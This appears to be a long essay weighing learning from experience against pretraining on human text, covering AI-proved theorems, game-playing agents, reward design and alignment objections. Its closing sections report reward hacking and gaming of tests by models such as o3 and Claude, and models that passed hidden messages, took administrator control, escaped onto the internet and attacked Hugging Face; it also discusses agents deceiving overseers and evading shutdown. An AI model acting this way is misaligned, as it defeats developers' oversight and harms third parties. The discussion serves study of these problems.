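All of these tests used problems with known answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can go beyond what people know. In the autumn of 2026, language models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, including some famous ones.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion," as quoted in *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

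On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

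In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. That month, a company called Physical Superintelligence also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones on a broad class of problems. Its research system, which used an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

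These results refute the claim that agents built around human data can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Claude and OpenAI's models began with human text and have since proved things that nobody knew. The matrix result is especially hard to explain as repetition of the most common expert opinion, because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, not 2.25.

These discoveries don't refute Silver and Sutton's more careful claim, which was about imitation alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how it trained the models that made them. OpenAI credited both pretraining and reinforcement learning when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the 722 manuscripts came from another model. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

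The length of the Riemann proof shows how little it explains to say that the proofs were latent in the base models and that reinforcement learning only made them more likely. In the literal sense, this is true of any text. But a model that wrote each line of Lean correctly 999,999 times in a million would produce 17 million lines without a mistake only once in about 24 million attempts. If Lean checked each line as the model wrote it, and the model could try again, even a model that was right half the time would need only about two tries per line. This is a rough picture, because real lines depend on one another and a bad plan may fail only much later. Still, a proof of this size is practically out of reach for a model that writes it all in one go, however many times it tries, so the model has to work in pieces and find out which of them are correct.

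Trying something and observing whether it works is experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, even if the model's weights don't change afterwards. So the Riemann proof supports their view that experience matters, but it doesn't show whether the model needed experience during training or only while working on the problem.

People also did part of the work. Riemann posed the question, and according to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge credits Claude with a vital suggestion near the end but steered the search himself, starting with an easier setting and moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. This sounds partly like the combining of separate knowledge that Abreu and colleagues studied, on a vastly larger scale. It is hard to tell whether the proof also contains a wholly new idea, because nobody has produced a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.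 It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

People therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. A weaker result from October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is easier to learn from. It sets a looser limit on how far the primes can stray from the estimate, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the AI's proof. Experts have also worked through the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In these cases, the models have added to what people understand as well as to what they know to be true.

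A more direct test of what reinforcement learning contributed would be to give the base model behind one of these discoveries the same problem, access to Lean and amount of computation. If it also found a proof, pretraining and a good checker would be enough. Only the companies can run this test, because they haven't released the base models.

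## Does learning from experience have to start from human text?

The models that proved new theorems in 2026 were all first trained to predict human text, so we can't tell from them whether a system could have proved those theorems without it. Sutton thinks human text is the wrong place to start, and Silver's new company plans to do without it. The usual objection is that an agent starting from nothing would hardly ever do anything worth learning from, so it needs human text as a prior to make its experience usable.

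### Ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to build agents without starting from human text. In the mid-2010s he worked on Universe, where agents operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this was far too early. Pressing keys at random almost never earned the agents a reward. Developers now train agents to use computers, but those agents start from a language model.

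Sutton often cites animals as proof that a mind can learn from experience alone. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, answers that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to start from random muscle movements. He concludes that most of an animal's ability comes from evolution, and that what looks like learning in a young animal is often just the brain maturing. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on internet text, which he calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining produces what he calls ghosts, imperfect replicas of people, and he thinks further training could make them more like animals.

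Patel objected that evolution and pretraining supply different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list their strengths and must mostly encode a way of learning. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair objection, but he thinks pretraining gives a network both facts and general procedures, such as how to learn from examples in its input. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove many of them and keep the procedures.

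If the procedures are what matter, human text may not be their only source. Laskin and colleagues' network learned how to explore a dark room from the recorded histories of reinforcement learning programs, without any human text. But those histories covered one narrow family of tasks, and nobody has a comparable collection for all of ordinary life.

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, defends human text by extending the comparison with fossil fuels. Coal and oil will run out, but civilization couldn't have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He expects language models to help build systems that learn from scratch, and he expects those systems to eventually outperform ones that start with human data. One weakness of the comparison is that a solar panel contains no coal, while a network keeps much of what it learned from text, and Sutton worries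 about what it keeps.

Patel also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are less different than Sutton thinks. He describes pretraining as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. Suppose a network picks a token according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the document. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the right token. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise p, while pretraining changes them to raise log p. The two are closely related:

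∇p = p × ∇log p,

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. So both methods push the weights in the same direction, but reinforcement learning pushes only p times as hard on average. If the network gives "blue" a probability of 0.001% after "The sky is", the push is 100,000 times weaker.

This supports Patel's claim that the methods are continuous and shows why one of them is so much slower for a beginner. It doesn't answer Sutton's objection that predicting a document has no consequences in the world.

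### Getting locked in

Sutton answers the argument for a prior mainly by appealing to history. He told Patel that people who start with human knowledge get "locked into the human knowledge approach" and then lose to those who don't. He admitted that he was speculating about why this happens.

Silver's own work shows that researchers can start from human data and later stop using it. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. The following year, the same team published a successor that used no human games. Starting with them probably helped the team discover which methods worked.

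Companies that depend on a product may find it harder to switch methods. Javed, the co-founder of Sutton's new company, told Sequoia that a different kind of algorithm will almost certainly give worse results at first, and that the large laboratories can't accept that. Earlier training can also limit a network. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept models close to the behavior of their base models. A random network would avoid that limit, but nearly everything it wrote would be nonsense.

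### Do children and hunters learn by imitation?

Patel told Sutton that children start by imitating the people around them, for example by trying to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton disagreed, saying that he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He told Sequoia that even at school, a teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris but can't say how to move the tongue to pronounce it. Javed added that if he copied Sutton's muscle movements exactly, he would make a different sound.

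Karpathy accepts this point. Animals watch one another, but no animal controls another's muscles, which would be equivalent to training a network on the correct output. He compares a pupil who studies a worked example to a model that has the example in its input, tries a similar problem and gets a reward if it succeeds.

However, people do copy one another in a looser sense. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that those steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children kept copying them. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement to Patel that psychologists' accounts of learning contain "nothing like imitation". One criticism in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is that Sutton was interpreting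 everything according to his own theory, with infants as his model of intelligence, while Patel was thinking of science and engineering.

The Arctic seal hunters in Patel's example need both kinds of learning. A young hunter can't copy his elder's muscle commands, so he has to practise. But he knows from watching which methods are worth practising, and this spares him most of the search, as a prior should. Sutton also told Sequoia that he treats animals as an inspiration, not a constraint, so even if no animal learned from examples, a machine still could.

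### What a pass or a fail tells a learner

Patel later put numbers on the case for a prior. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p and finds out only whether it passed, it gains on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A learner who reads the right answer gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given to that answer.

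| Chance of being right | Bits from reading the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing the right cooling rate. The chemist's published sentence would give it about 10 bits of information, whereas a pass-or-fail experiment would give it about 0.011 bits on average, nearly 900 times less. If the agent ran a hundred experiments, they would all fail with 90% probability. But if a prior raised its chance of success to 50%, each experiment would provide about 88 times as much information on average.

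Patel uses this to explain why self-play works so well. An agent that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result provides close to one bit of information, even when the agent plays badly. For other tasks, developers try to choose problems that get harder as the agent improves.

An episode can also take a long time to produce its one bit. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token late in pretraining still carries about 3 bits that the network couldn't predict. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 generated more than 10,000 tokens on a competition problem before its answer was marked right or wrong, which is less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent might generate a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour or two, so it would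 get millions of times less information per token than in pretraining.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A network may not learn everything it could from a token, and a developer can give partial credit for partial success. The bits also differ in value. Success at a task nearly always matters to whoever set it, while many of the bits in a web page concern the exact wording of a hasty comment. He guessed that reinforcement learning would make models very good at the tasks they practised, without the broad, unplanned gains that pretraining had brought.

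Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare adding computation during reinforcement learning with adding it when the model is in use. A gain that takes 100 times as much computation in use typically takes 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Ord expected increases of that size to become impractical soon. Models have continued to improve quickly, but OpenAI has also returned to larger pretraining runs, so this progress doesn't show how far reinforcement learning alone would have taken them.

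### Learning from more than reward

These calculations are all for an agent that learns only from the final result. The chemist also learned from what she saw during her forty failures, such as whether she had powder or sludge, when the liquid turned cloudy and what happened when she cooled it faster. Sutton made the same point, "We learn from all the data," when Patel suggested that reward contains too little information.

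His design for an agent has four parts. The first builds a description of the current situation from what the agent perceives. The second, the policy, chooses actions. The third, the value function, predicts how much reward will follow. The fourth, the transition model, predicts what each action will cause. The transition model can learn from every observation, with or without a reward.

The value function also gives the agent something to learn from before the end of an episode. Temporal difference learning, a method Sutton developed, updates the agent after every step according to

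δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value predicted before the step, V(s′) the value predicted after it and r any reward received on the way. (γ makes later rewards count for less, as before.) Suppose an agent expects a 10% chance of getting crystals, and then the first specks appear in the flask and its estimate jumps to 60%. With a reward of 1 for crystals and γ close to 1, δ is about 0.5, and the agent can reinforce what it has just done without waiting days for the final result. This works only if the value function is already fairly accurate, which takes experience or a prior.

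Patel grants that people learn mostly from observation. An entrepreneur whose company fails has learned far more than the fact that it failed. But Patel had heard from researchers that the simplest equivalent for a language model, training it on everything it observes, doesn't work very well in practice.

### Go without human games

Silver and colleagues tested the value of a human start in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Their program, AlphaGo Zero, knew the rules of Go and began with random moves. It learned in a loop:

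1. The program played against itself. Before each move, it used its network to search through possible continuations.
2. The network learned to predict which moves the search had preferred and who eventually won.
3. The improved network made the next round of searches better.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The original AlphaGo had learned from about 160,000 human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had started with human games.

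The match against Master doesn't cleanly test the effect of starting from human games, because Master also relied on features of the game that people had designed by hand. In a second experiment, which came closer, the team trained a network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. However, the network trained on human moves never practised against itself, so the experiment compares imitation with experience and doesn't test whether learning from experience works better after imitation.

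AlphaGo Zero also got much more than one bit from each game. A commenter on Patel's essay pointed out that AlphaGo's network learned to copy the results of its own search, which could supply hundreds of bits a game. For AlphaGo Zero, a position has at most 362 possible moves, including passing, so identifying the best one takes up to 8.5 bits. A game of 200 moves could supply up to 1,700 bits, though many moves are predictable. AlphaGo Zero could generate this information only because it knew the rules, which an agent in the chemist's laboratory would not.

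### StarCraft and Minecraft

Learning from human games helped much more in the video game StarCraft II. A player commands an army in real time without seeing most of the map, and has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Oriol Vinyals, Silver and colleagues described their program AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games by fairly strong players, which put it above 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%.

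The researchers also used human games throughout the second stage. They penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from human play, and rewarded it for following strategies taken from human games. Versions trained without human data did far worse.

Self-play still needs a prior here, even though every game between evenly matched opponents gives an informative result. Two bad players can each keep winning half their games without either discovering a good strategy. They learn from the results which of the strategies they have tried is better, but nothing about those they haven't tried.

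Enough computation and some help from the designers can sometimes make up for a lack of human games to learn from. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, another complex team game, from scratch, and beat the world champions in 2019 after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Its designers had also written rewards for intermediate achievements and programmed some decisions by hand, such as which items to buy.

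Minecraft gives a more direct comparison. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. They had plenty of online videos of people playing, but the videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed. These missing key presses are like the missing muscle commands Sutton describes. The team paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the keys from the picture, then used it to label 70,000 hours of video. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

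After more training, first to imitate the early part of the game and then with reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that started with random weights and got the same rewards never learned to reliably collect wood, which is usually the first step.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues later built Dreamer, which found diamonds in Minecraft without any human play, so the earlier result no longer looks like strong evidence that the game requires human examples. Dreamer learns a world model and then practises inside it. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) reports that every training run found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed, compared with eight years for the 70,000 hours of video.

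Dreamer had an easier version of the task. It only had to get a diamond, it could craft an object with a single command, and blocks broke faster than usual. People had also chosen twelve milestones on the way to a diamond and attached a reward to each. Dreamer's result still supports Sutton's reply, because its world model learned from everything Dreamer observed, including the many attempts that earned almost no reward. But given this result, Sutton's remark to Sequoia that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it seems too strong. In the same conversation, Javed narrowed the claim to models built on concepts the agent has discovered for itself.

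In 2025, Hafner and two colleagues described a later version, Dreamer 4, which learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model rather than relying on imitation alone. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of test episodes without having played the real game during training. An agent can therefore learn from human records how the world responds, as well as what people would do in it.

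### Self-play with a language model

If self-play works in Go without human games, a language model might also invent its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, has one model both set and solve puzzles about short computer programs. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

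The model earns rewards for both setting and solving puzzles. The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds. The highest rewards therefore go to puzzles that are very hard but still possible. A model with 7 billion weights began with a single trivial program as its example, and its average score on separate coding and mathematics tests rose by about 10 percentage points. The gain was larger in mathematics than in coding, although the model had practised only on code.

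The "zero" in the title means that this stage of training used no problems written by people. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already pretrained on trillions of tokens, including a lot of code. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would have hardly any puzzles to solve.

Bo Liu and colleagues at Meta argue that such a model still needs new material from outside. When a model invents questions from what it already knows, its mistakes can reinforce one another and the questions become repetitive. In *SPICE* (2025), the model plays two roles. As question-setter, it reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As solver, it has to answer without seeing the document. The question-setter gets the most reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which is also where H(p) is highest. Across several models,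 scores rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning.

In SPICE, the model starts from human text and also practises in an environment that includes it. Sutton and Javed might not object, since Javed told Sequoia that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture.

### Consequences without rewards

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), by Kai Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Ohio State University, tests whether a language model can learn from what it observes when there is no reward. Suppose a recording shows an expert using a shopping site. At each step, the model also tries some actions the expert didn't choose and records the resulting pages. The researchers use these records in two ways. They train the model to predict the result of each action. Separately, they show it the actual results, have it explain why the expert's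 choice was better, and train it on the explanation.

Both methods usually beat plain imitation across eight environments, including websites, household tasks and simulated scientific experiments. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model with 3 billion weights succeeded 41.8% of the time after imitation alone and 60.2% of the time when it had also learned to predict the results of its actions. Agents with early experience and an eighth of the expert recordings also did better on WebShop than agents that imitated all of them. When the researchers added reinforcement learning in environments with a checkable reward, the agents with early experience generally still finished ahead.

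These results are encouraging for Sutton's claim that an agent can learn from all its data, and they suggest that the difficulty Patel had heard about is partly due to method. They also support the case for a prior, because the agents already understood web pages when they began, and the experts' recordings led them to situations worth exploring.

### Two companies that want to start elsewhere

Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe so far, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, without pretraining. In *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, Adshead (2026) calls the systems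 it wants to build "superlearners". Google Cloud will supply the computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Three of the six people who joined Silver as co-founders had worked with him on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led its reinforcement learning and will do the same at Ineffable. All three know from their own experiments how badly an agent can do in a complicated world without human examples. The company confirmed the appointments in September but declined to say more, and it doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

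Sutton and Javed are starting on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 they left Keen Technologies, video game programmer John Carmack's research company, to found Oak Lab. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes the lab as in its earliest stages. Sutton and Javed plan to hire slowly, up to perhaps ten or fifteen people. Sutton said on Sequoia's podcast that he had talked to his hosts, who are investors, about funding, but Oak Lab doesn't appear to have announced a sum.

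Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what the human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible today because just storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

The design comes from a talk by Sutton, which NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* summarises. The agent learns continually, with a separate rate of change for each weight, as Sutton described to Sequoia. It also builds its own concepts in five steps. In the chemist's laboratory, it might first notice, without a person having to tell it, that cloudiness is a useful feature of a solution. It would then set itself the task of making a cloudy solution clear, learn a procedure for doing so, learn what the procedure leads to, and use that knowledge when it plans.

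Parts of this design have experimental support. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of image apart. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th. Networks that regularly replaced a few little-used units with new random ones kept their ability to learn. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, also mentions an early test comparing an Oak Lab algorithm called NetworkIDBD with standard gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights.

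These experiments concern how a network can keep learning, which would be just as useful to an agent that began with human text. They don't show that an agent could learn chemistry, or even language, without that text. In June, Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Within months, language models were proving new theorems with Lean checking their work, so in mathematics at least, something outside the model can evaluate the output.

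It is too early to count the lack of results against either company. Javed expects the new algorithms to do worse than existing ones for a while, and Sutton hopes for much better continual learning within "the next couple years". Language models will probably have improved a great deal by then, so a system that starts without human text will have more to catch up with.

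## Where would the rewards come from, and would they be safe?

An agent that starts without human text has no examples of what people want, so it must learn its goals from its reward. AlphaProof's reward was easy to define because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but no comparable test exists for a goal such as improving a user's fitness. Silver and Sutton propose a way to build rewards for such goals, but critics doubt that it is safe.

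### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which measure the effects of an action. They think the world is full of suitable signals, such as exam results, profit, energy use and pain. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they and two colleagues argued that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, where "scalar" means a single number.

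In the 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton accept that one fixed signal doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose AI that users can direct. They sketch an alternative:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A separate neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, including measured signals, and outputs one number, the reward. For fitness, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps.
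3. The agent learns to act so that this number is as high as possible over time.
4. Now and then, the user reports how satisfied they are, and further training adjusts the reward network to fit.

The agent optimises the measurements, and the outer process optimises the user's satisfaction. A fitness tracker counts steps all day, but a user might give an opinion only once a week, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

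Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a simple one shows how the scheme could work and how it could go wrong. Suppose the reward network starts with

R = 0.4 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.3 × (hours of sleep / 8) + 0.3 × (60 / resting heart rate),

where no fraction can count for more than 1. The user begins with 5,000 steps, six hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 75. Three months of real exercise would bring this to 8,000 steps, seven hours and 68. But the agent could also get someone to attach the tracker to a paint shaker, an example from Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

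| What happens | Reward at first | Reward after the user complains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Three months of exercise | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Paint shaker and sleeping pills | 0.94 | 0.91 |

At first, the paint shaker scores higher than exercise. When the user finds out and complains, the network cuts the weight on steps to 0.1 and raises the other two to 0.45. Exercise now scores higher than the paint shaker, as Silver and Sutton would hope. But if the agent also persuades the user to take sleeping pills that bring recorded sleep up to eight hours, the shaker and pills together score higher than exercise. The user can complain again, but each correction fixes only a trick that somebody has noticed.

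Part of the trouble is that a weighted sum lets an easy item make up for a missing important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in checklists for grading language models. One alternative is to give credit for a group of items only if all of them hold. A fitness reward, for example, might count steps only if resting heart rate also fell. This would defeat the paint shaker, but not every trick.

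### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents the goals their designers intend, which he calls the technical alignment problem. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will consist of such agents, but he argued in an April 2025 post that their plan for steering the agents would fail.

Byrnes first objects that an agent can game the specification, meaning it gets a high reward in a way nobody intended. Letting users adjust the reward doesn't remove this problem, because a capable agent could also get good feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user. He pictures the reward network as choosing weights for a hundred different signals. If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit", though he admits he is partly guessing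 at the design.

Goals can also generalise wrongly even when the reward is right. An agent compares plans using its value function, which predicts reward from past experience and may be wrong about a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has never taken an addictive drug and refuses it, although it would feel very rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is good for them, but if an agent edited its own reward, its programmer would no longer know what it was aiming for.

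An agent that keeps learning usually corrects such mistakes, since a disappointing result updates the value function. Byrnes makes exceptions for situations the agent deliberately avoids and actions nobody can undo. For example, if the agent copies itself to a computer outside its developers' control, the update comes too late.

Developers currently deal with both problems by training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off if it misbehaves, and changing the reward or the environment before trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years but to fail once an agent can plan around it, the way a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. An agent with the wrong goal would then behave well while anyone was watching and look for a way to avoid being switched off. There might be warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he fears developers would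 just train these away and think they had solved the problem.

Byrnes argues that today's chatbots are mostly friendly because pretraining turns whatever people wrote directly into the model's own behaviour. An agent trained by reward learns differently. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. Likewise, by watching people be kind, it can learn how kindness works without coming to value it. Most people value kindness because they have innate social drives, but nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward function. Byrnes therefore expects such agents to be indifferent to whether people live or die, and to cooperate only when cooperating benefits them.

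This argument applies much more strongly to Ineffable Intelligence's plan to skip pretraining than to the joint paper, which allows an agent to build on a language model and so perhaps keep some human habits. It is also better support for the claim that kindness won't come automatically than for the claim that agents will turn against people. Still, the possibility of disaster is reason enough to want a better plan than a sketch.

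### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. They also see three safety benefits in learning from experience.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when circumstances change, and it could notice when its behaviour worries or upsets people and stop. But noticing is not enough to make it safe, since a swindler also notices when a victim gets suspicious. Safety also depends on whether the reward makes the agent want to fix the problem or only to appear to have fixed it.

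They also argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent told to make paperclips began using up the Earth's resources, they say, signs of human concern would change its reward before it finished. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. The paper also concedes that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Correction depends on people noticing the problem while they can still change the reward, and Byrnes doubts that they will.

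Finally, AI might improve more slowly than people fear because physical experiments, such as drug trials, take time. These delays would slow an agent in the chemist's laboratory, but they would have little effect in mathematics or software, where an agent needs only a computer.

Sutton is less worried than the joint paper might suggest. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Some people do benefit, but the fear could still be justified.

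A reader made a better reply in the comments on Byrnes's post, arguing that gaming the reward would hold back capabilities as well as safety. AlphaZero became superhuman because nobody can cheat at Go, whereas an agent rewarded for papers that look good will write papers that only look good. Developers would therefore have to solve much of the problem before they could build a very powerful agent. Byrnes answered that they could wait before giving the reward. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, a person can press a reward button after the money has arrived and someone has checked how the agent made it. This would keep working, and making money, until the agent could seize the button.

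Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for research on alignment itself, because people can sincerely approve of a wrong argument. The reader replied that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Much of their disagreement is about whether that holds for alignment research. It is easy to check that money is in the bank, but experts have argued about alignment for years without agreeing on which ideas are sound.

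Someone else suggested that an agent would get negative feedback for trying to coerce people while it was still weak, and would learn not to. Byrnes compared this to saying that AlphaZero can never discover a queen sacrifice because it learns early that losing the queen is bad. A capable learner revises its early lessons when it finds exceptions that lead to higher reward.

### Do models already game their rewards?

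In the same comments, Byrnes predicted that companies would fix the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, "in the very near future without any new ideas". He expected ordinary correction to keep working for some time and to fail only with much more capable agents.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested o3 before its release. In one task, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation needed for accurate timing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research problems, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program.

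Early examples of gaming often came from programs that had no information about what their designers wanted, such as one that steered a racing boat in circles to collect points. Ignorance doesn't explain o3's behavior, because when METR asked whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. In another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs for each version, these differences mean little, but neither added instruction solved the problem.

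Some evidence suggests that training with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, contributes to models gaming such checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find rules such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the direction of each train, which was enough to pass a check of whether each answer was right. The shortcut appeared in models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not in models without that training, such as GPT-4.5. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether reinforcement learning amplifies gaming or the model already had the tendency from earlier training.

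By September 2026, companies had still not fixed the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many newer cases. It is a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. In June, the coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming test. An AI auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. More capable models cheat in more elaborate ways, though studies disagree on whether they cheat more often.

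The most serious case involved OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. Rogero reports that OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. The company then removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. This falls well short of the permanent loss of control that Byrnes fears, but OpenAI missed the problem for two months and its first fix failed.

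Byrnes was therefore too optimistic about the near term. The reader who expected reward gaming to hold back capabilities looks partly right, since the most impressive progress of 2026 came in mathematics, where Lean's proof checker is hard to game. But models also got much better at programming while still cheating at it, so developers evidently don't have to stop the cheating to make models more capable.

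### Repairing the check or punishing the cheat

One remedy is to have a second model watch for cheating and lower the reward when it finds some. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the monitor can't detect. METR prefers to repair the scoring program whenever the monitor finds a weakness. A repair of this kind worked for the developers of Gaia2, a set of agent tests. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging it. The trick stopped working after the developers added a check on style.

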